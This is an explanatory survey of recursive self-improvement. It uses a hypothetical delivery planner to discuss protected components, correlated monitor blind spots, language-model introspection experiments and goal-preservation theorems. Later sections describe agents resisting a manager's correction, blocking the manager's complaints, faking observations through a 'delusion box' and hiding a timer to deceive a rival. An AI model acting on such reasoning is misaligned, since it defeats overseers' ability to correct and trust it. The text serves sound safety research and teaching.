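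The weak point is the assumption that each level matters less than the one below. It may well hold for ordinary gains but is much less likely to hold for faults. If a reviewer deleted the tuner's code for reading records, the firm would lose the tuner's whole contribution of 1,000 kilometres.

The boring levels of 3-Lisp don't have this problem, since they run known code on known code and a machine can safely skip them. But a reviewer in a self-improving system is useful only when it does something the levels below would not have done, and the more useful it is, the harder it is to argue that it doesn't need checking.

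### Two designs with a protected part

Some designers accept that the chain of monitors must end somewhere, and they choose the endpoint in advance. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues took this approach with AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which they describe in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013). An AERA system starts from a seed, a small amount of code written by its designers. It then builds models of its surroundings and of itself, adding components as it learns and discarding those that perform badly. A prototype learned, by observing people, to converse with them in real time using speech and gestures.

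AERA's designers exclude some parts from rewriting, such as the management of motivations, the machinery that handles the system's goals. If the system could rewrite that machinery, it might escape the constraints its designers had imposed. Nivel and colleagues call the result bounded autonomy. The system's mission and its limited time, memory and knowledge also bound what it can do, but only the exclusion of parts works by preventing the system from changing specific code.

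The rest of AERA changes by trial and error. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a 2015 paper, reports that Nivel and Thórisson considered experiment the only tractable approach to self-programming and rejected proofs of correctness for that purpose. The dialogue prototype is evidence that a system can learn a difficult skill while part of it stays fixed, but it did not test whether the protection would hold in a system that stood to gain by getting round it, as EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic did.

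Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, is meant for machines whose main controller is too complex for engineers to verify. That controller runs the machine most of the time, with a much simpler, verified controller kept as a fallback. A switch monitors the machine's state and must hand over control while the simple controller can still bring the machine back to safety.

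We can calculate when the planner's switch must hand control from the tuner to a plain hand-written rule. Suppose that in one night the tuner can at worst double the gap between the vans a district needs and the vans it gets, while the rule always halves it. Suppose the firm can survive a gap of up to 60 vans, and the switch checks the gap once a night. The switch must hand over as soon as the gap exceeds 30, because another night under the tuner could turn a gap of 35 into one of 70. If the tuner could triple the gap in a night, the limit would drop to 20.

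The switch monitors only the gap, not the tuner's code, so the method remains valid however the tuner rewrites itself. But the calculation depends on how much harm the tuner can do between checks. A later version might act more drastically than any the engineers had studied, and a limit of 30 would then be too high. The firm could address this by capping the number of vans the planner may move in one night. The tuner would have to be unable to change that cap as well.

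AERA and Simplex guard against different failures, and a designer could use both. Under Simplex, the tuner could come to pursue the wrong goal, and the switch would do nothing as long as the gap stayed small. AERA's protected motivations are meant to prevent that, but they provide no verified fallback if a sound goal leads to a disastrous plan.

### The price of a fixed part

A fixed part limits how far the system can improve, and how severely depends on what the part does. The program beneath 3-Lisp's tower limits speed, but it places almost no restriction on which programs the tower can run. The Simplex fallback is more restrictive. A very good tuner might recover from a gap of 50 vans, but the switch would have replaced it with the hand-written rule once the gap passed 30, because that rule might not cope with a larger gap if the tuner failed. Improving the tuner does not raise that limit.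 To raise it, the firm would need a better fallback or better evidence about the worst the tuner could do.

A fixed part also cannot repair its own faults. In most software this is tolerable, because the designers can fix the protected code themselves. That is harder with AERA, which Nivel and colleagues require to operate for its whole mission without its designers' intervention. Its operators can give it only indirect instructions, which it evaluates using its own knowledge. A mistake in the management of motivations could therefore last as long as the mission. The less outside help a system will get, the simpler its fixed part should be.

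Removing every fixed part would create a different problem. Koch argues that any definite judgement of a change needs a standard that stays fixed during the judgement, a principle he calls local evaluative closure. Suppose the planner's gate tests the old tuner with a penalty of one point per kilometre, then raises the penalty to two points before it tests the new one. The new tuner may score lower even if its routes are better, so the two scores can't be used to decide which tuner to keep.

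Koch's principle requires a standard to stay fixed only while it is being used in a judgement. The standard itself can be judged and revised later. For example, two reviewers could take turns. The first would stay fixed while it judged a new version of the second, and the second would then stay fixed while it judged a new version of the first. Every judgement would have a stable standard, and every part of the planner would still be open to revision.

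The firm would lose its protection against errors that build on each other. If the first reviewer mistakenly accepts a version of the second that approves everything, the quality of the first reviewer's next version is left to chance. Suppose each judgement has a 1 per cent chance of letting in such a reviewer, independently of the others. Over 100 judgements, there is about a 63 per cent chance of this happening at least once. A permanently fixed reviewer with the same error rate would let in bad tuners just as often, but its mistakes would not change the reviewer itself, so it could still reject the next bad tuner.

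## How well a system can monitor itself

The 1 per cent error rate in the last example was an assumption. Whether real reviewers could do as well depends on three properties, and a monitor can have any one of them without the others. A monitor is accurate if its reports match what happens. Its reports have causal use if they guide the change that follows. It is independent if it does not share the faults it is looking for.

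A measure of a monitor's accuracy has to count false alarms as well as missed faults. A monitor that flagged every revision of the delivery planner as faulty would catch every fault, but the planner could never improve. Causal use depends on how engineers connect the parts. An accurate evening printout of the planner's strategy has no causal use if no program reads it. Connecting an inaccurate monitor could be worse than having none, because the planner would undo good revisions and keep bad ones.

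Being good at a task does not guarantee that a system can monitor its performance accurately. Koch cites work by Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan showing that how accurately people judge their own performance is separable from how well they perform. Two students may both get 70 per cent of their answers right, while only one can tell which answers are wrong. People also confidently explain decisions they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the face they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed.

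### Monitors that share a blind spot

Suppose the planner has two monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of faults escape both. If they miss exactly the same faults, 10 per cent escape and the second monitor adds nothing. If half of each monitor's misses lie in a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, about 5.3 per cent escape, made up of the 5 per cent in the blind spot and about 0.3 per cent that both miss by chance.

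Adding more monitors with the same blind spot gives these escape rates:

| Monitors | Independent misses | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.05% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.005% | 10% |

A stack of monitors built from one language model is unlikely to match the results in the independent column. Different prompts and random sampling can make some misses independent, but a fault that the model cannot recognize under any prompt will pass every level.

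The problem is worse if the same model also writes the revisions. Suppose it fails to recognize 10 of every 100 faults. A tuner built on the model checks its own work and removes the 90 faults it recognizes. A reviewer built on the same model then receives only the other 10 and catches none of them. Engineers who had tested the reviewer on a sample drawn from all 100 would have measured a catch rate of 90 per cent.

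Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this kind of dependence among language models that judge the output of other systems. In their main set of ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for equally correlated errors gives the same figure:

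n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. The result stays below 1/ρ, about 4.8, however large n becomes, so a hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. For the planner's two monitors, a correlation of 0.21 would let 2.9 per cent of faults past both, nearly three times the rate if their misses were independent.

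Shared errors can also distort a gate's comparison of an old version with a new one. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system looked significantly better only when they ignored the dependence between judges.

Using a monitor from another company may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with decision models, a different kind of automated judge, and finds that the two kinds make correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to high effort. Shared training could explain the overlap, but so could unstated conventions in the marking scheme or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

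Using different evidence is a better way to gain independence. For example, a count of parcels that customers report as late does not depend on whether any model can spot the error in the tuner's code. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples that engineers can use to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share.

### What language models can report about themselves

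The easiest way to monitor a system built on a language model would be to ask the model what is happening inside it. An experimenter can test the model's answers by changing something inside it and asking about the change.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first released by Anthropic in October 2025, tested whether the company's Claude models could detect a concept inserted into their internal processing. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after asking it to talk about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and treated the remainder as the model's representation of dust. He then added this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to report an injection before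 using the word, and then name the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength, and made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the reply was, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

A monitor with these rates would be a poor fault alarm. Even 100 trials without a false claim are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. If one revision in a hundred were faulty, a monitor that caught 20 per cent of faults and had a 3 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about fifteen false alarms for every correct one.

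Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He placed the word "bread" in Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a useful monitor's should, but tampering with that state could therefore make the report false.

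Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test on two large open models using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7 per cent. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9 and 12.9 per cent of the time respectively. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it. Detection of this kind could be used to stop a revision but would give little help in repairing it.

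Part of the effect comes from a tendency to say yes. At Qwen's best layer and a high injection strength, the model also agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Its detection rate at that layer was higher than this, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B shows no detection beyond the tendency to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection shifted its answers towards "yes" just as strongly on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

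*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected patterns to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. Some features in the layers soon after the point of injection respond to these patterns and suppress later features that would otherwise produce a default "no". The version of Gemma that had only its initial training on text could not tell injections from controls. In OLMo, another open model, the ability appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the internal direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Ordinary training after the initial stage therefore seems to create the ability but also suppress much of it.

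*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the main objection to calling this introspection. Lindsey's trials either contained an injection or did not, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both detected injections in the original test, but they also labelled many of the new trials as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the prompt" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection.

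Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. Stability doesn't require such a process, since Ashby's homeostat corrected itself without representing anything. But a self-modifying system must be able to tell an internal fault from an unusual input. If the planner cannot distinguish the effects of a bad revision from those of a snowstorm, it will discard good revisions whenever it snows.

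Models can also hold information about a change without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that the probabilities behind Qwen-32B's answers carry traces of an earlier injection that the answers deny. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found the same gap more widely. He altered the internal workings of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, asked each whether anything had changed, and compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he changed nothing. Over more than 78,000 measurements, the models' answers did not distinguish the two, scoring 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect discrimination. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected the changes with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in another.

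A later experiment shows that an unreported state can still affect behaviour. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected into Qwen2.5-32B a pattern that earlier researchers had associated with descriptions of pain. The model never named it in 2,880 trials. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent under a pattern for sadness. A probe could distinguish the two patterns almost perfectly.

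Ferrara's results favour monitors that read activations over monitors that rely on the model's own reports. Training can improve those reports, and smaller models in the pain experiment learned to name the injected state on every held-out task. But models trained to report some states often reported "nothing" for new ones, so training may cover only the faults that engineers have already thought of. In a self-modifying system, a revision to the model's weights could also change the activations that a probe learned to read.

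The positive and negative findings do not directly conflict, because the clearest detection occurred in large models at favourable settings, while Ferrara tested smaller models with stricter controls. He leaves open whether larger or closed models can do better. For the models tested so far, a self-report is weak evidence that a revision has left the model working as before.

### Does lasting self-improvement need self-knowledge?

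In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents need metacognition of their own to keep improving across many kinds of task. They use metacognition to mean assessing one's abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating whether the learning worked. Metacognition is extrinsic when these decisions follow a fixed procedure written by people, and intrinsic when the agent makes them itself.

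They expect fixed procedures to fail when the task changes or when the agent becomes more capable. For example, a procedure that teaches reasoning by checking final answers will not teach a robot to grip a cup. A loop that relies on the agent to check its own solutions becomes less effective once the agent's skill at producing solutions exceeds its skill at checking them.

One useful example is Voyager, an agent that learns to play Minecraft. It tracks its own skills and chooses what to learn next, and it outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by an expert. This is good evidence for letting an agent plan its own learning in one game, but much weaker evidence for letting it evaluate itself, because Voyager never revises its method of learning.

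The argument about checking also counts against intrinsic evaluation. If an agent cannot tell its good solutions from its bad ones, putting it in charge of evaluation does not give it that ability, and it removes an independent check. Fixed procedures can become a bottleneck, but people can revise them as the agent improves. Liu and van der Schaar themselves favour sharing the work between people and agents, which is a more modest position than strictly requiring intrinsic metacognition.

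*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) makes the stronger claim that lasting self-improvement begins only above an "introspection threshold". The paper bases this threshold on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones.

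Their mathematics starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let φₑ be the function that program e computes, and let f be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. There is then a program e for which

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

so e behaves exactly like the program that f makes from it. If f turns each program into one that prints the original's code, then e prints its own code. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code. The theorem then supplies a program that does all this to itself.

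They prove that a program of this form can reach any other program through a finite series of changes, including changes to how it modifies itself. Conversely, they prove that a finite, self-contained program that can direct complete changes to itself must have a working body, a description of that body, and an interpreter that reads the description.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that improvement decays below some threshold of self-modelling and can continue above it, but they have no measure of that threshold. They think current language models fall below it, which they present as a judgement about the evidence rather than a consequence of the theorems.

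The theorems give the conjecture limited support. A program that can rewrite itself into any other program can also rewrite itself into a bad one, and nothing in the result makes it favour good ones. The requirement for a self-description applies only to complete self-modification by a self-contained program. The delivery planner has a reviewer that never changes, so its self-modification is not complete, but it might still improve its routes for years. Living things carry a description of themselves in their genes and have machinery that reads it, but their lineages became more complex without any organism simulating its own workings.

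Zhang and colleagues also point to language models that stop improving after a few rounds of self-correction. But they cite evidence that models struggle to correct their reasoning without outside information about the right answer, so poor feedback could explain this just as well as poor self-simulation. They also acknowledge that training on a model's own output can degrade later models even if the system can simulate itself perfectly.

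Self-simulation would make a monitor more accurate, but not independent of the system it monitors. Suppose a delivery planner could predict every consequence of a revision exactly, but its evaluation ignored parcels delivered to the wrong address. It could approve a revision even after predicting that the change would cause such errors.

### The metacognitive loop

A system can monitor itself usefully with much less than a complete description of itself. The metacognitive loop, designed by Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis, has three steps: note an anomaly, assess it, and guide a response. The system needs expectations about its own performance, a way to look for the cause when an expectation fails, and a set of responses.

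In the planner, the loop might expect between 5 and 20 late parcels a day. One day 50 are late, and the loop notes an anomaly. To assess it, the loop replays the day's orders under the previous strategy, using the travel times that the vans recorded. If the old strategy would also have delivered about 50 parcels late, the likely cause is the weather or the traffic, and the loop keeps the new strategy. If only 12 would have been late, the loop restores the old strategy. If the replay gives no clear answer, the loop alerts the manager.

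The replay distinguishes an internal fault from an unusual input, which the language models in Singh and colleagues' test failed to do. It relies on delivery records rather than the tuner's report of its own revision. The assessment also makes the loop more selective than Ashby's homeostat, which switched settings at random.

A monitoring loop detects only departures from the expected range of the measures it tracks. If a delivery system's loop tracked only late parcels, it would not flag a revision that sent vans past a school at closing time. Gradual decline can also go undetected if the expected range is updated from recent results. Detecting it requires comparing performance over longer periods.

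## Whether a system would keep its own goals

A monitoring loop evaluates revisions using the measures it has. If the delivery planner could edit its own score, a revision might drop late parcels from the score, and a loop that used the new score would have no basis for rejecting the revision. Designers can protect the score, as AERA's designers protected its motivations. But some researchers argue that a capable system would leave its score alone even without protection, because changing it would rate poorly under the current score.

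### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro made this argument about advanced AI systems of any design in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The argument relies on a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. The planner's score, parcels on time minus a penalty for every kilometre, is a utility function. When a system is unsure where an option will lead, it calculates the option's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding up the results.

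The argument has five premises:

1. The system has a utility function.
2. It judges every option by the utility function it has now, including the option of changing that function.
3. It can foresee how a successor would act.
4. A successor with a different utility function would do less well by the present one.
5. The system chooses the option it judges best.

The system therefore keeps its utility function. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, describes an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, the altered agent is worse than useless, because it works against that goal for the rest of its existence. A faster algorithm is attractive because its benefit also lasts for the rest of the system's existence. Omohundro therefore expects systems to change their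 methods readily but hardly ever change their goals.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, an agent acts in steps. At each step *t* it chooses an action in the world, *a*ₜ, and also chooses what it will be at the next step. In the policy version of the model, it chooses its next policy:

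(aₜ, πₜ₊₁)

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Self-modification here means replacing the whole policy. The planner's nightly revisions do not count, because a single policy can already specify how the strategy will respond to any set of records.

In the utility version, the agent chooses its next utility function:

(aₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Its successor then acts optimally according to that function. In both versions, the agent can modify itself in any way at any step. No real agent has this much power over itself, but a guarantee that holds for this agent also holds for weaker ones.

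The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts it by a factor γ < 1 for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, receiving a utility of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted utility of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that estimate total future utility differently. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function throughout, but assumes that modifying itself won't change the policy that chooses its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that its successor's policy will choose the later actions.

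Suppose the planner's utility for a day is the share of parcels it delivers on time, and it expects a utility of 0.8 a day if it keeps this function. It could switch to a function that assigns every day a utility of 1. Its successor would then have no reason to prefer one route to another and might deliver 0.3 of its parcels on time. The switch would take effect tomorrow, so it would not affect today's deliveries.

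| Agent | Function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Present | Successor's | 8 | 3.5 |

The figure of 3.5 is today's 0.8 plus 0.9 × 3, since 0.3 a day for ever is worth 3.

The hedonistic planner changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that for any hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that gives everything a 1 is an optimal policy. Their example is a chess program that submits its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it change its utility function by submitting a command. After one such command, it gains nothing by winning. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts its successor's actions.

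The corresponding theorem shows that self-modification makes no difference to the value an ignorant planner calculates. The planner may therefore modify itself by accident and cause itself damage without having expected any gain.

The theorem for realistic agents shows that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions just as good by the original utility function, whatever kind of modification it makes. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose today's policy is optimal but picks a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the present policy. Picking it was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can reach through its own choices, so a successor may have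 absurd plans for other situations that it will never carry out.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent values changes as the realistic agent does. An earlier result suggests that "only if" is too strong. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an agent that picks the best available combination of action and successor will always pick itself as successor. His proof assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor change the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. He thought this reasonable, since an agent has no reason to bother with a change that brings no improvement. The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites itself only after proving a benefit, applies the same rule to its utility function.

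Everitt and colleagues dropped the requirement of strict gain. Their realistic agent can break ties in any way without doing harm, whereas Hibbard showed only that one harmless optimal policy exists. They also point out that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents. Under his rule, the ignorant planner in the example would see a tie at 8 and keep its utility function. But the rule gives it very little protection, because if switching also promised to save a minute of computing time that the planner valued even slightly, the tie would become a strict gain and the planner would switch without foreseeing the collapse in deliveries.

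### Keeping the goal but faking the evidence

A system can keep its utility function and still stop doing what its designers intended. The realistic chess program would not change its utility function, but Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out the program altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies this possibility with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. The paper considers four kinds of agent that differ in what they maximize.

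An agent that maximizes a reward signal will program the box to show it the maximum reward. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent assumes a perfect reward when there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

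P > 1/(2 − r)

A planner that expects 0.8 from honest deliveries would edit the delivery records once it was about 83 per cent confident that it could.

A goal-seeking agent also uses the box if it can fake the observations that mark success sooner than it can reach the goal. A prediction-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

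Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment read and rewrite their code. In a simplified case, the reward agent's code can be replaced only by a program that always sets its own reward to zero. The agent already gives itself full reward through the box, so it can lose reward only if something changes its code. It therefore does best by behaving exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, which preserves its goal but does nothing useful for its designers.

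An agent whose goal is to survive may also stop exploring. Suppose that whenever it tries a certain action, the environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this pattern likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes safe. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these claims without fully proving them, and their agents have unlimited computing power.

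Hibbard's remedy is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one of his examples, an agent can observe a switch that takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent earns a point whenever its last action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. If it fakes its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it has a reason to keep watching.

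This reason depends on the world staying partly unpredictable. Once an agent has learned a fully deterministic environment, further observation doesn't improve its predictions, so honest observation no longer has an advantage. Hibbard also supports the approach with only two small examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. For the planner, the remedy would be to score it by its best estimate of where the parcels are instead of by the entries in a file it can edit.

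### Small errors that grow

The theorem for realistic agents requires the first policy to be exactly optimal, which no practical planner could achieve. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined four ways an agent can fall slightly short: it does not always choose the best action, its utility function is slightly wrong, its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong, or it discounts the future too heavily. Only the first of these can make losses grow exponentially.

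They call an agent an ε-optimizer if its choice has an expected value within ε of the best available. Suppose such an agent modifies itself, and its successors lose an amount δ, measured from day *t* onwards. Viewed from the first day, discounting shrinks that loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ. The first choice remains within its tolerance as long as this discounted loss is no more than ε, so the expected loss on day *t* can be as large as

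min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with *t*. The second is the most that the agent could ever lose.

For a planner with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a perfect future is worth 10, so the planner may fall short by 1 per cent. It could adopt a series of successors that deliver every parcel on time for 44 days and then leave all the vans in the depot for ever. Measured from the first day, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, about 0.097, which is within the tolerance. Measured from day 45, it is the full 10. Lighter discounting only delays the worst case. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same tolerance of 1 per cent, the collapse could not come before day 460.

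A fixed planner, which cannot modify itself, would avoid this failure if its error stayed within 0.1 on each new day, as Tětek and colleagues assume. It would have to choose again on day 45, and leaving the vans in the depot would put its error far above 0.1. A self-modifying planner can leave that day's choice to a successor whose error has no such limit. The comparison therefore depends on assuming that the fixed planner stays within the limit every day. A fixed program that was within 0.1 of the best on its first day, but contained a timer that stopped deliveries on day 45, would fail in the same way.

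Errors of knowledge do not build up like this. Suppose a planner always makes the choice it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a day. With γ = 0.9, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, whether or not it can modify itself. If its utility function is right but its probabilities for the next observation are off by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. Excessive impatience can also cause large losses, but their limit depends only on the true and mistaken discount factors, not on how long the planner has been running. In each case the planner judges its successors by the same mistaken knowledge and never accepts one that is worse by that standard, so it passes the error on without enlarging it.

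Setting ε to zero gives a much shorter proof of the theorem for realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only with probability one, not in every case, as Everitt and colleagues claimed. The difference matters only if some observations have probability zero, which the definitions in both papers exclude.

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that typical agents would do so badly. The loss in discounted value, measured from the first day, never exceeds ε, so it would not trouble someone who cared only about that value. The result is worrying when designers care about the distant future and added the discount factor only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute. It also assumes that nobody corrects the agent. A metacognitive loop like the planner's would detect on day 45 that no parcels had arrived and could restore an earlier version,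 if the successors had left the loop in place.

An agent that knew it made mistakes might be more careful about modifying itself. Tětek and colleagues doubt that this would necessarily help, because its reasoning about its own mistakes would be prone to the same error. Real systems can also change in ways nobody chose. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless fine-tuning or accumulated experience can make a language model less safe.

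### When changing a goal serves it

A perfectly rational agent with full foresight may still gain by changing its goals. Omohundro gives three exceptions to his argument and considers them all odd cases. An agent's utility could depend on which utility function it has stored, for instance if it valued time during which that function was zero. An agent short of memory might delete a part of its long utility function that it never expected to need. The third exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats.

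Suppose a rival firm could take over the planner's loading bay. The rival would gain 8 points and the planner would lose 10. The planner could retaliate by blocking the rival's vans, in which case the rival would lose 20 points and the planner another 5. A planner guided by its present score would never retaliate, because the bay would already be gone and it would only lose more points. A rival that can read the score knows this and takes the bay.

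If the planner adds a bonus of 6 points for retaliating, retaliation would gain it 1 point under the new score, so the threat becomes credible. The rival would end up 12 points worse off if it took the bay, so it stays away. Under the old score, the planner has saved 10 points by changing its goals. But the rival must believe that the change is permanent, and the old score gives the planner a reason to hide a timer that will later remove the bonus.

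Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extend the point to cooperation, bargaining, promises and resistance to blackmail. In each case, others must be able to see at least part of the agent's utility function.

The planner in this example changes its goal even though, like a realistic agent, it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present score. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent's observations cannot depend on its self-modifications. Hibbard's proof similarly assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. Neither result, therefore, shows that a system would keep its goals when dealing with others that can inspect its code. Whether Omohundro's third exception is really odd depends on how common such systems become.

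### Systems with no settled goals

Many systems have no explicit utility function to preserve. A planner might contain hundreds of rules that favour some deliveries over others but no single score that combines them. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to turn such implicit goals into an explicit utility function, partly so that its successors preserve the same goals.

He also argues that inconsistent preferences harm the agent that has them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in a circle, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better. Other agents can exploit such preferences for profit, and a system that can examine itself has a reason to remove them before that happens.

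Removing circular preferences changes the system's goals, though, and the argument for goal preservation does not cover how to do it. To break the circle, the traveller must drop at least one of the three preferences. The preferences do not determine which one to drop, and each choice produces a successor with a different favourite city.

Preferences can also be incomplete without being circular. Suppose the planner prefers one plan to another only if it delivers at least as many parcels on time, uses no more fuel, and is better on at least one of these counts. When one plan is more punctual and the other uses less fuel, the planner has no preference. If it also refuses to move to any plan that is worse than one it has already turned down, nobody can lead it step by step to a plan worse than the one it started with. One successor might count a litre of fuel as equal to one late parcel, while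 another counts it as equal to ten. Neither would choose a plan that the original ranked below an available alternative. The original therefore has no grounds for rejecting either, and its goals could shift towards punctuality or towards saving fuel without any step that it would have opposed.

### Mistaken goals are just as stable

The argument applies whether or not the goal is good. An agent that wanted to burn books would protect that goal for the same reason as one that wanted to preserve them.

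Suppose the manager discovers that the planner's utility function doesn't count parcels delivered to the wrong address, and wants to add a penalty for them. Checking addresses would take time and reduce the share of parcels delivered on time from 0.8 to 0.7. Under the planner's current utility function, accepting the correction would lower the value of the future from 8 to about 7. A realistic planner would therefore reject the correction and, if it could, stop the manager from making it. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance among the problems with realistic agents. Omohundro expects technical barriers to fail too, because a capable system would treat anything that obstructed its goals as a problem to solve.

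Letting the utility function itself improve, for example through the manager's complaints, can give a realistic planner a reason to stop learning from them. If each complaint replaces the present function with a better one, every future replacement would serve the present function less well. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent would modify itself into one that does not learn values. The agent may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility, even when its model of the world is wrong.

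The problem is less severe if the planner has a fixed goal of satisfying the manager and treats complaints as evidence about what that involves. Complaints then change the planner's beliefs but not its utility function, so it has a reason to keep receiving them. But the designers must state the fixed goal correctly at the start. If "satisfying the manager" were defined as receiving no complaints, the planner could succeed by blocking the manager's messages, and it would resist any attempt to correct the definition.

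## Proving a change before making it

A planner can use its present score to judge a successor only if it can work out what the successor will do. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their realistic agent had this foresight. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines*, must instead prove, from axioms about itself and its surroundings, that a rewrite will raise its expected utility before it may make the change. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

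### A program that reasons about its own code

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver does the useful work, such as planning routes, and can be any existing method. The proof searcher looks for rewrites and for proofs that they would help. A rewrite can alter the solver, the searcher or the way the two share computing time.

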